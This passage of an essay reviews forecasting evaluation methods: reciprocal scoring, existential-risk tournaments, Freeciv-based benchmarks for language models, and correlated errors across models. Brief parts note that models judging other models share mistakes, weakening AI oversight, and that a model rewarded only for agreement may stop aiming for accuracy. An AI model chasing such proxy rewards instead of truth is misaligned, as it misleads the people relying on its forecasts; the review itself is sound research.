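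The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives in 2020. The correlation between their rankings was 0.83, where 1 means the same order. It was lower for their more optimistic and pessimistic estimates (the 25% and 75% numbers), at 0.60 and 0.74. Together, the teams expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save 48,000 lives if combined. Their separate estimates for the three measures add up to about 65,000, so they sensibly allowed for overlap. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save no lives that year.

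Two teams can agree on a ranking and still be wrong. Only two questions in this experiment resolved, both about total deaths, and the forecasters did poorly on both. The median forecast was about 280,000 deaths for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. The US reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance to more than 300,000 deaths in all of 2021. Other published projections for 2020 were similar. We cannot blame reciprocal scoring for the error, because the experiment had no comparison group scored on accuracy and covered only one epidemic. But the result shows that forecasters with excellent records can share a large error.

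Later research gives a rough check on the policy rankings. Karger and colleagues cite a study of European regions that, like their forecasters, found restrictions on large gatherings among the less effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order first among single policies, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the order in their study was stricter than most American ones. That may be true, but a forecast about a policy that nobody tried is hard to refute.

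### A proposal for existential risk

In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed using reciprocal scoring to forecast existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The simplest version, which they call shadowing, pairs each long-range question with a second question about another team's median forecast. Forecasters learn within days how well they answered the second question. Karger and colleagues predict that this quick feedback will make forecasters more careful, so their accuracy will decline more slowly as the horizon lengthens. In their illustrative curves, forecasts are most useful to policymakers at horizons of 5–10 years without the method and 20–40 years with it, but these curves are based on assumed rates of decline, not data. Feedback on other people's opinions also teaches forecasters about the long-range question only to the extent that those opinions are right.

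Teams would also design questions for each other. For a distant event X, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, a team looks for an earlier event A that would change people's minds about X. A panel of superforecasters then estimates the chance of X with and without A, and the team's question gets the score

(difference between the two average estimates) / (average spread of estimates within each case).

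If the panel puts the risk at 20% with A and 5% without it, and estimates vary by about five percentage points in each case, the score is 3. The proposal contrasts a question about AI's programming ability with one about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, which would score close to zero. The score removes irrelevant questions, but it measures whether forecasters think A matters and agree about how much. If they share a mistaken theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe, questions based on that theory will score high.

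The proposal scores explanations against real outcomes. Each team explains its forecasts to the other, and an explanation earns credit if it improves the readers' Brier scores. If a reader moves from 30% to 50% and the event happens, her penalty falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so the explanation earns 0.24. An explanation that persuades people of something false loses credit. This safeguard works only for questions that resolve soon enough to score, so readers of a persuasive account of the year 2100 would have to rely on the reputation its authors had earned on short-range questions.

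Teams would also predict each other's estimates of how much various policies reduce a risk, as in the pandemic experiment. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree because they share misconceptions, and that this problem is worse for policies than for explanations. They hope to reduce it by giving teams the best questions and explanations from the earlier stages. They think scores based on other people's forecasts should be trusted only if they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict real events.

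### Later tests with people

The Forecasting Research Institute soon tried some of these ideas in a large tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting catastrophic and existential risks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so most of the money rewarded other things, including persuasive arguments, forecasts of intermediate events, and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

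The institute is testing whether those guesses are an early sign of who makes reliable long-range forecasts. It hopes to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, so most of the evidence is years away. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its account of the tournament, reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-range accuracy and views on existential risk, although the institute had hoped that accuracy might show whose views to trust. Therefore, even a perfect prediction of the other participants'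 views would not show which of those views was right.

Studies of closely related methods give mixed support. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. People scored against a proxy for the truth were about as accurate as people given Brier scores, and more accurate than people given no score. In an earlier study of Australian film revenues, people earned more if their guesses were close to the median guess. Their guesses were better than random, but much less accurate than their guesses on other questions that were scored against real revenues. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so the scoring method may not explain the gap. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of scoring people without outcomes, finds the evidence for them sparse and weak, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

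### Objections

In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander was enthusiastic about the 2021 experiments but suggested an easy way for two teams to agree. He had once looked into pandemic policies, decided that one paper was clearly the best, and adopted its results. Forecasters on both teams could do the same, so he would not have been very impressed if their forecasts had matched that paper. The 2021 study does not answer this objection. It discusses forecasters who expect the other team to be biased and argues that people with strong records will expect each other to be accurate, but two accurate and honest people can both trust the same mistaken paper.

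Some evidence suggests that the incentive to copy affected even this elite group. In an anonymous survey of 19 participants after the pandemic experiment, twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else, typically about 15% away from their true belief. Seven respondents gave as a reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The effect was small among these participants, who knew each other's reputations for accuracy, but its direction was consistent with the theory.

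Three of the 19 also said they had departed from their true beliefs because they might have information that the other team lacked. The researchers propose large teams as a remedy, but their own teams had twelve members, not the 50 in their example of the obscure article. If each person has the same 10% chance of finding the article, a team of twelve would miss it 28% of the time.

To counter collusion between friends on opposite teams, Karger and colleagues suggest anonymity, monitoring how people work, and comparing forecasts with those of several teams or of randomly chosen members of other teams. Alexander doubts this would stop a determined cheater, but notes that most tournaments can be cheated in theory and work anyway.

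Good forecasters may also give worse forecasts if they expect the other team to be careless, because they do best by predicting the careless answer. Here too the researchers rely on recruiting people with strong records, which seems adequate for a small team of superforecasters. But the method then depends on first finding people who have forecast real outcomes accurately, and only short-range questions can provide that evidence.

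### From people to language models

The pandemic teams consisted of different people who did their own reading and had earned their reputations on questions with known answers. Developers who replace them with language models would need an equivalent for each of these three features. Two copies of a model have learned from the same text, so each can use its own answer to predict the other's, even if they are anonymous and can't communicate. Models from different companies may give more independent answers, though they too may retrieve the same article when they search the web.

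Unlike the Prolific participants, a language model may also have been trained on many superforecasters' published answers and could imitate them. Superforecasters cared about accuracy before anyone offered them a prize for agreement, but a model rewarded only for agreement may not aim for accuracy unless its developers have also trained it on questions that resolve.

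## Experiments in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers can quickly get an answer to any question about the future, however long its horizon. They can also run the same years twice and change one thing the second time, a comparison nobody could make for the pandemic teams' mask mandate. But the answers are about the simulation and may not hold in the real world, a problem climate scientists have long faced.

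### Perfect-model experiments

In a perfect-model experiment, researchers treat one run of a climate model as reality and use other runs of the same model to forecast it. The forecasts follow the same laws as the simulated reality and start from almost the same conditions, so their errors come from chaos, the growth of tiny differences over time. The forecasts' accuracy shows how predictable the climate would be if the model were right.

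Bushuk, Msadek and colleagues (2018), in *Regional Arctic sea–ice prediction*, did this for the extent of Arctic sea ice. They picked 36 starting points from a 300-year simulation and ran the model forward 12 times from each, for three years. At the start, the 12 runs differed only by random changes of about a ten-thousandth of a degree in the temperature of the sea surface. Each run in turn served as reality, and the average of the other eleven served as the forecast. One of their scores is

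skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of always predicting the long-run average),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the long-run average.

In the model's simulated world, forecasts of total ice extent still had some skill after 35 months, the longest lead tested. With the long-term trend removed, the same model's forecasts of the real Arctic between 1981 and 2016 had skill for five months at most. The real forecasts started from imperfect measurements and used imperfect physics, so better data and a better model might close part of the gap.

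They might not close the whole gap, because the model may be easier to predict than the Arctic. Bushuk and colleagues compared how long unusually high or low ice cover persists in each. For total ice extent, it persists longer in the model than in the observations, so 35 months is probably an overestimate. In the Labrador Sea it persists for less time in the model, so the experiment probably underestimates what forecasters could achieve there.

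Other forecasts seem to show the same kind of underestimate. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, discuss cases where the average of many model runs correlates better with the real world than with the individual runs. This shouldn't happen if the runs behave like reality. The best-known case is the winter North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects European weather. The evidence is mixed and often depends on a few unusual winters, and after ten years of debate the cause is still unknown. A perfect-model score is therefore a limit on how well the model's world can be forecast, and it applies to the real world only as far as the model resembles it.

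Nobody has a model of politics or technology good enough to use in this way. But researchers can also use a simulation to test a forecaster. If the questions are about a computer game, running the game forward gives the right answers.

### A benchmark built on a strategy game

The Forecasting Research Institute has built a benchmark of this kind, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). It uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Simple programs play every side. The researchers freeze each game at turn 60, describe its state in a written report, and ask language models what will happen later. Then they resume the game and score the forecasts.

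A typical report has about 300 lines of tables and events, with maps. In one game the leading civilisation, Komi, had 19 cities and 261 gold at turn 60, while two of its four rivals held no territory. One question was whether Komi would have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and a matching question was how many it would have. For numerical questions, models estimate the values that the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

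The 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones have horizons from 30 to 210 turns. They all come from 11 games, and a war that ruins one civilisation can change the answers to many of them at once, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

Another 727 questions ask about the state of the game at turn 60, which the report already gives. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely answered these almost perfectly, so misreading the report does not explain their errors about the future. Those errors grew with the horizon. The average CRPS, rescaled so that different quantities can be combined, rose from 0.134 at 30 turns to 0.639 at 210. The average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150, then fell slightly to 0.264 at 210. At 150 and 210 turns, the average model did worse than a constant answer of 50%, which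 scores 0.25.

There is no good human score for comparison. In a small pilot, ten people from the general population answered 24 numerical questions about two of the worlds by dividing their probability among five ranges. Their average CRPS was 0.171 (lower is better), and their combined forecasts scored 0.154. Giving each range 20% would have beaten both, with a score of 0.152. Lee and colleagues treat the pilot only as a check that people can do the task. A pilot with superforecasters would be more informative, because a test of forecasting skill should give good scores to people who have shown that skill elsewhere.

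### Changing one thing and playing on

Someone deciding whether to fund the project on respiratory infections needs to know how much the money would change the chance of success. In a game, researchers can measure this kind of effect by copying the saved file, editing the copy and continuing from there.

Lee and colleagues edited games by either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. They had nine models forecast the edited games, both with and without being told about the edit. All nine did better on average when told, though the gains were small.

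In a control test with one model, Claude Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless condition to the questions hardly changed the model's Brier score (0.165, against 0.169 without it). Adding the real switch to a republic raised the score to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but the reaction made its forecasts much worse, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in the main test.

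A larger experiment with the same game suggests that models overreact. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, generated 475 worlds and compared edited games with unedited re-runs. They also made placebo edits, which should have almost no effect. For each type of edit, they scored the predicted effects by

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects),

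so a model that always predicts no effect gets zero. In the main setting, all eleven language models scored below zero, and nine scored below −0.3. Most of them predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they got its size badly wrong and changed their forecasts about as much for the placebos as for the real edits. On this evidence, a model's estimate of how much a project would help deserves less trust than its forecast of what will happen anyway.

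### Better at 30 turns, worse at 210

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 28 models on the Freeciv questions to test whether generally more capable models make better forecasts at every horizon. It ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests. On numerical questions, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, measured by CRPS, was +0.67 at 30 turns. At 210 turns it was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse.

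The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. It stays negative when the researchers leave out any one company's models, and it strengthens to −0.68 when they keep only the most capable model from each family. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and the pattern may not hold for its successors.

The problem was not visible in Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions, where more capable models did better (a correlation of +0.45). The difference does not come from the wording of the questions. Merrill and colleagues converted the numerical forecasts for four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) into yes-or-no forecasts. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.50 when they used the Brier score and −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts with CRPS.

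The main cause is the highest of the five numbers, which the outcome should have a 90% chance of falling below. Komi's treasury grew from 220 to 261 gold in the last five turns of the report. Extending that growth in a straight line gives about 2,000 gold at turn 270, but repeating the same percentage growth every five turns gives about 340,000. Treasuries in these games rarely grow for that long without a setback. In 91% of the worlds, the treasury ended up more than 40% below an earlier peak.

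The penalty on the highest number is 0.1 times its difference from the outcome if the outcome is below it, and 0.9 times the difference if the outcome is above it. Suppose the treasury ends at 500 gold. A model whose highest number was 2,000 gets a penalty of 150, and a model that allowed for faster growth, with a highest number of 20,000, gets 1,950. The two models might still give the same probability that the treasury will exceed 261 gold, in which case their Brier scores on that question would be identical.

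For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy on the highest number went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns, while the correlation for the lowest number hardly changed. More capable models detected growth and allowed for more of it, but they didn't allow for collapse to a matching degree.

The more capable models gave wider ranges, so they were not overconfident in the usual sense. Their highest numbers were also better calibrated. At 210 turns, 90% of outcomes should have fallen below a model's highest number, but only 61% did for the average model, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. They were often right to forecast higher values, but some of their forecasts were so high that a few enormous misses dominated their average score. The treasury questions contribute much of this effect. Without them, the correlation for the remaining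 quantities that often fall is −0.26 at 210 turns, which could be chance (p = 0.18).

The result therefore depends on how heavily a score penalizes enormous misses. In CivWorldBench, the more capable models were generally better at forecasting quantities. But Li and colleagues measure treasuries on a logarithmic scale and limit how much a model can lose in any one game, so their score would largely hide such misses. The right score depends on the decision. The Brier score suits the question of whether respiratory infections will halve by 2040, because that question has a single threshold. A hospital planning for a new epidemic needs to know how many patients might come, and an upper estimate a hundred times too high would be useless.

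### Artificial epidemics

To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues replaced the game with 50 artificial epidemics. On each day, the number of new infections is

β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number now infected, N is the population, and β is the rate of transmission. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow exponentially. Between day 70 and day 149 a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30–70%, and the epidemic peaks and declines. The models saw 60 days of rising figures, without being told what the numbers were, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

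When a series grew at an accelerating rate and then dropped, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. In a control test, the series rose in a straight line before a similar drop, and the correlation was +0.61. A drop alone therefore does not make the correlation negative; the growth before it must also be accelerating. Merrill and colleagues report the same pattern in historical data on house prices, inflation and disease.

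Every artificial epidemic ended in decline, so models that allowed for continued growth could only score worse for it. Merrill and colleagues did not test series that accelerate and keep growing, where the same forecasts might have done well. The Freeciv games are a fairer test in this respect, because nobody chose them for ending in collapse.

A further experiment compared base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The base versions had only learned to continue text, while the assistant versions had been trained further to act as assistants. Each of the four versions continued 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times. The table gives the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

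| Version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.04 |
| 70 billion, assistant | 230 | 1,100,000 | 7.25 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.77 |
| 405 billion, assistant | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.77 |

On the epidemics, greater model size and further training each made the forecasts worse, and combining them made the forecasts worse still. An average error of 10¹⁶ daily infections is absurd when the largest simulated population was one million, but the models were given no indication that the numbers counted people. In the smaller model, further training made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics but had little effect on the median. In the larger model, the share was 63%, and the median also rose sharply. None of these effects had appeared yet in forecasts 16 days ahead.

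The experiment covers only one family of models and does not show which part of the further training caused the harm. Developers still have reason not to assume that the next, larger model will forecast better over long horizons because it does so over short ones.

### Scoring against many re-runs

A single game still has only one, noisy outcome. Lee and colleagues propose continuing each game many times from the same position with different random numbers, then scoring forecasts against the share of runs in which the event happened. If q is the true probability, p the forecast and f the share in N runs, the expected penalty is

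E(p − f)² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/N.

Scoring a forecast against the share of simulated runs in which the event occurs divides the noise term in the expected Brier score by the number of runs. If the event's true probability is 20%, the noise falls from 0.16 with one run to 0.0016 with a hundred. The share also meets Witkowski and colleagues' condition for a proxy, because it equals the true probability on average.

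In the real world, it takes about 150 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 20% from one who says 7%. In a simulated world, researchers could instead use about 150 re-runs of a single question. These would only show which forecaster was right about that one game position, so researchers would still need many different games.

Forecasters also have less information than the simulator uses. The share of runs in which an event happens depends on everything in the saved file, including facts the report leaves out, such as how aggressive a ruler is. Even an ideal reader of the report could not infer the exact share.

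Li and colleagues re-ran games with new random numbers to estimate the best possible score for someone who knows the complete state and rules of the game but not the future random draws. This is like a perfect-model limit, except that the model really is perfect. On numerical questions, where extending past trends scores 0, they estimate the limit at 0.68. The best language model scored 0.37. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.27 on its own and 0.37 with tools and a manual based on the rules and on 447 other worlds. Because the limit assumes knowledge of the complete state, some of the remaining gap may reflect information that the models could not see rather than bad forecasting.

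### From the game to the real world

If forecasting a game requires the same skill as forecasting real events, the same models should be good at both. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' Brier scores in the game with their scores on ForecastBench's questions about real data series, and found a rank correlation of +0.43. The correlation was +0.63 for questions about the game 30 turns ahead, +0.17 at 150 turns and +0.48 at 210.

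These correlations are moderate, and general ability could account for them. The game scores correlated slightly more strongly with the Epoch Capabilities Index (0.48) than with real-world forecasting. Li and colleagues report higher correlations with real-world leaderboards, between 0.79 and 0.95, but each is based on only four to six models. The correlation with the combined leaderboards is 0.73, no higher than the 0.76 correlation between their game scores and a general index of ability. Nearly all the real-world questions had short horizons, so these correlations cannot show whether a model that forecasts well 210 turns ahead would also forecast well twenty years ahead.

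Freeciv turns also have no set equivalent in real years. Bushuk and colleagues could check whether ice persisted for as long in their model as in the Arctic. A similar check for Freeciv would have to compare the rise and fall of its civilisations with that of real states, and it is unclear how best to do this.

Freeciv's rules stay fixed throughout a game, so a forecaster can learn them. Forecasting 2040 is hard in large part because the rules may change, for instance if someone invents a new kind of vaccine. Li and colleagues vary the rules between games, which tests whether a model can adapt to an unfamiliar world but not whether it can foresee rule changes within a world.

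The opponents are also simpler than people. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting programs with fixed rules may not carry over to adaptive, human-like adversaries. In the standard version of Freeciv, several of the computer players' personality traits had little or no effect and wars rarely ended, so Li and colleagues had to modify the game.

The reports also make forecasting easier because they are accurate and organised, and contain most of what a forecaster could use. A forecaster working on respiratory infections has to find the evidence, judge which sources to trust and notice what is missing. Leaving out that work makes it easier to see how well a model reasons from given facts, but the resulting score doesn't measure how well it does research.

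The game is especially useful because it gives models no consensus to copy. Language models have read plenty about strategy games, but nobody has published a view on how many cities Komi will have at turn 240. A model that does well on such questions must have worked something out from the report, even if only by extending a trend. However, a model that forecasts well in Freeciv might still repeat expert opinion when asked about 2040, where there is a consensus to copy.

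## How alike are language models' errors?

Reciprocal scoring is a poor measure of accuracy if both groups of forecasters make the same mistakes. Language models may well do so, because companies train them on overlapping text, much of it from the public internet.

### Why agreement can hide most of the error

Suppose that each model's forecast is

forecast = truth + shared error + own error.

Each forecast is the event's true probability plus a shared error, which is the same for every model that answers the question, and the model's own error, which is independent of the others'. For example, ten models might estimate the chance that respiratory infections will halve by 2040, with a typical shared error of 15 percentage points and a typical own error of 5. If the true chance is 20% and the shared error raises the forecasts by 15 points, the answers will cluster around 35%, mostly between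 30% and 40%.

Someone who sees only the answers will notice that they differ from their average by about 0.05, and may take this as the margin of error. But the average itself is typically off by

√(0.15² + 0.05²/10) ≈ 0.151.

A single model has an error of 0.158, and averaging it with the other nine barely reduces that. If the models' errors were just as large but independent, averaging all ten models would reduce the error to 0.05.

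If we split the models into two teams of five and score each model by its squared distance from the other team's average, a typical model gets an expected penalty of 0.05² + 0.05²/5 = 0.003. A model that avoids both errors and reports exactly 20% gets 0.15² + 0.05²/5 = 0.023, nearly eight times as much.

More disagreement can even accompany better forecasts. If we swap the two numbers, so that the shared error is 0.05 and the own error 0.15, the models differ three times as much but their average is off by only 0.069. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an old identity that explains this:

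squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average.

In the original example, this is 0.02275 = 0.025 − 0.00225. Before the question resolves, only the last of these numbers is visible.

### Mistakes on tests with known answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Across pairs of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% if models picked at random among the wrong options. Across pairs of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42%, against 13%. Random picking understates the agreement to expect, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, but models that pick the same plausible wrong option still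 share an error.

More accurate models made more similar errors. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions both got wrong. Being from the same company added only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same accuracy advantage added about five points, while a shared company or architecture added seven or eight.

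Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It starts from the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. It then corrects for the agreement one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

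CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 70% on four-option questions. Independent models would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time, or 52% in all. If the observed agreement is 64%, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy, especially among models further trained to follow instructions.

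Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend in both studies. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as sharing a mistake. Both studies also used models that are now old. A newer test of fifteen models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Because this is an average, it does not show whether stronger models' errors are more alike. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

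Shared mistakes also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as the answer key for the rest. Each key made weaker models look better than they were and stronger models look worse, since a model that is right where the key is wrong gets no credit. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B marked a small model from its own family correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Reciprocal scoring among models would have the same weakness if the reference team were less accurate than the forecaster it scores.

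The evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give strikingly similar responses to requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute its claim that the responses to this request fall into two clusters. They also object to its baseline, the similarity between responses to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. They still found some similarity in their reanalysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. None of the results they dispute concerns whether models' responses become more alike as the models become more capable.

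### Mistakes on forecasting questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without web search. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models. But two perfect forecasters would both report the true probability, so their errors would be identical and the correlation would be 1. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared mistakes and chance in how the questions resolved. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but these come from earlier work on different questions.

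His data contain a clearer sign of shared error. All three models leaned towards "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, which is unlikely to be chance over 568 questions.

For n forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent forecasters is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Taken at face value, Spiro's correlation makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. The ten models in the example above, which have a correlation of 0.9, are equivalent to 1.1.

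Three models are too few to show whether shared forecasting errors grow with capability. The nearest evidence is a 2026 study by Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found that more accurate models' forecasts correlate more strongly with the combined forecasts of people. Accurate forecasts have to resemble each other to some extent because they are all close to the truth, so this finding does not show whether the remaining errors become more alike.

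Combining models' forecasts is useful, so the models don't share all their errors. In 2024, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* reported that twelve models together were statistically indistinguishable from 925 human forecasters on 31 questions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models with a prediction market, which is a harder test, and finds that the models' average had roughly twice the market's Brier score. It attributes the difference between the two results to how the humans forecast, since the 925 people worked separately, while traders in a market keep reacting to each other.

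The gain depends on which models are combined. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tried all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination had two forecasts from an open model that they had trained further on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, though it ranked third on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that the remaining models could easily make up for the loss of either. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on and give no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are uncertain.

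Peng and colleagues used ForecastBench data on 70 models to test how often a combination of two weaker models could match the strongest model in their group. A plain average of the two did so for 6% of pairs. Weights learned from other resolved questions raised the share to 28%, and using more than three models brought little further gain. Weights for questions about 2040 would have to come from short-range questions, and they might not fit the longer range.

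Adding more forecasters can also make a combined forecast less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament about new business ventures in which the best single model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. A combination of all 20 models did worse, and so did one that included the human evaluators.

### Trials of peer scoring among models

No one seems to have published a trial of reciprocal scoring among language models on long-range questions. Researchers have worked on related methods, mostly for questions with known answers.

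*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction. Several models answer a question, and in each round one answer serves as the source and another as the target. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target answer. The source scores well if it helps the expert, on the assumption that honest, informative answers predict other answers better. Ten participants and three experts require 300 rounds per question. The method could expose a model that gives false answers while the others are honest. But if all ten models have taken the same figure from the same article, an answer that repeats the figure predicts the others very well.

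*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rules this case out in its proof by assuming that the models' reports are independent once the truth is fixed, and calls the assumption natural because the models run separately. But the models on Helm also ran separately, and two of them, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

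*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward and scores responses in groups of 64. It notes that truth-telling is optimal only in a large enough group, and that the required size depends on a prior unavailable to the mechanism. As with people, the serum rewards stating beliefs, including any shared error.

Models in a prediction market also shared mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten trading agents, mainly copies of Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. All ten were right together or wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Copies of one model can be expected to share errors, but they are also the cheapest way for a developer to fill two teams.

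### Making the errors differ

Mixing models from different companies costs little, and some evidence suggests it helps. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) gave 202 questions to groups of three models, which made forecasts, read each other's reasoning and revised their forecasts. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one of these models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that deliberation improved accuracy only in the mixed groups, though the study did not test whether this was because their models made different errors. If the trend Kim and Goel found continues, mixing models from different companies will help less as models improve.

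Developers can also give each model different sources to read. The same survey describes an experiment in which agents with separate pieces of evidence herded less and revised their forecasts more than agents with identical evidence. Separate sources can remove only the part of the shared error that comes from the reading. Suppose that, in the ten-model example, half of the shared error's variance comes from one article that all the models retrieve and the other half comes from training. If separate sources turned the first half into independent errors, the average would be off by 0.112 instead of 0.151.

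Putting people in the reference group would help if they made different mistakes from language models. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people and language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. They also prove, in a mathematical model, that someone who doesn't know how accurate an AI system is can still be sure of gaining from it if its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own and its forecasts have at least a known minimum relationship with the truth. With positively correlated errors, this guarantee requires a more accurate system or a less accurate person, and the system's accuracy on long-range questions is unknown.

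People and models still know somewhat different things. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* found that averaging human and machine forecasts worked better than showing the models the human median and letting them revise. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly worse than market prices on a set of heavily traded markets, but a combination of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, beat both. On an easier set of markets, adding the price did not help. I expect human forecasters to be most useful where they have experience missing from the models' training text, such as running vaccine trials.

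Training models on separate collections of text would address a more direct cause of shared errors, but none of these studies tried it. Aitchison and colleagues speculate that distinct training may explain why Grok 4 differs from other models. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough. Separate collections could also contain the same expert opinion in different words, in which case the models would still share it.

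Byun and Wilder propose training models to provide information that people lack. When outcomes are available, a developer could do this by rewarding a model for how much it improves the group's Brier score. Without outcomes, rewarding a model for differing from the group does not work. If ten models cluster around 35% and the truth is 20%, answers of 20% and 50% would get the same reward because they are equally far from the cluster. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten models on prediction markets, gives a real example of unhelpful difference. Intellect-3 had the lowest error correlation but forecast poorly even where the market was most uncertain. A developer could train for useful differences on short-range questions, but these differences might not be useful in forecasts for 2040.

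## Does a model forecast or repeat the consensus?

If a language model gives 2047 as the year when machines will outperform people at every task, it may have inferred the date from evidence or repeated it from a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2047. That figure probably appears many times in the training data of any model trained since then, so we can't tell from the answer alone where it came from.

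### How models come to copy

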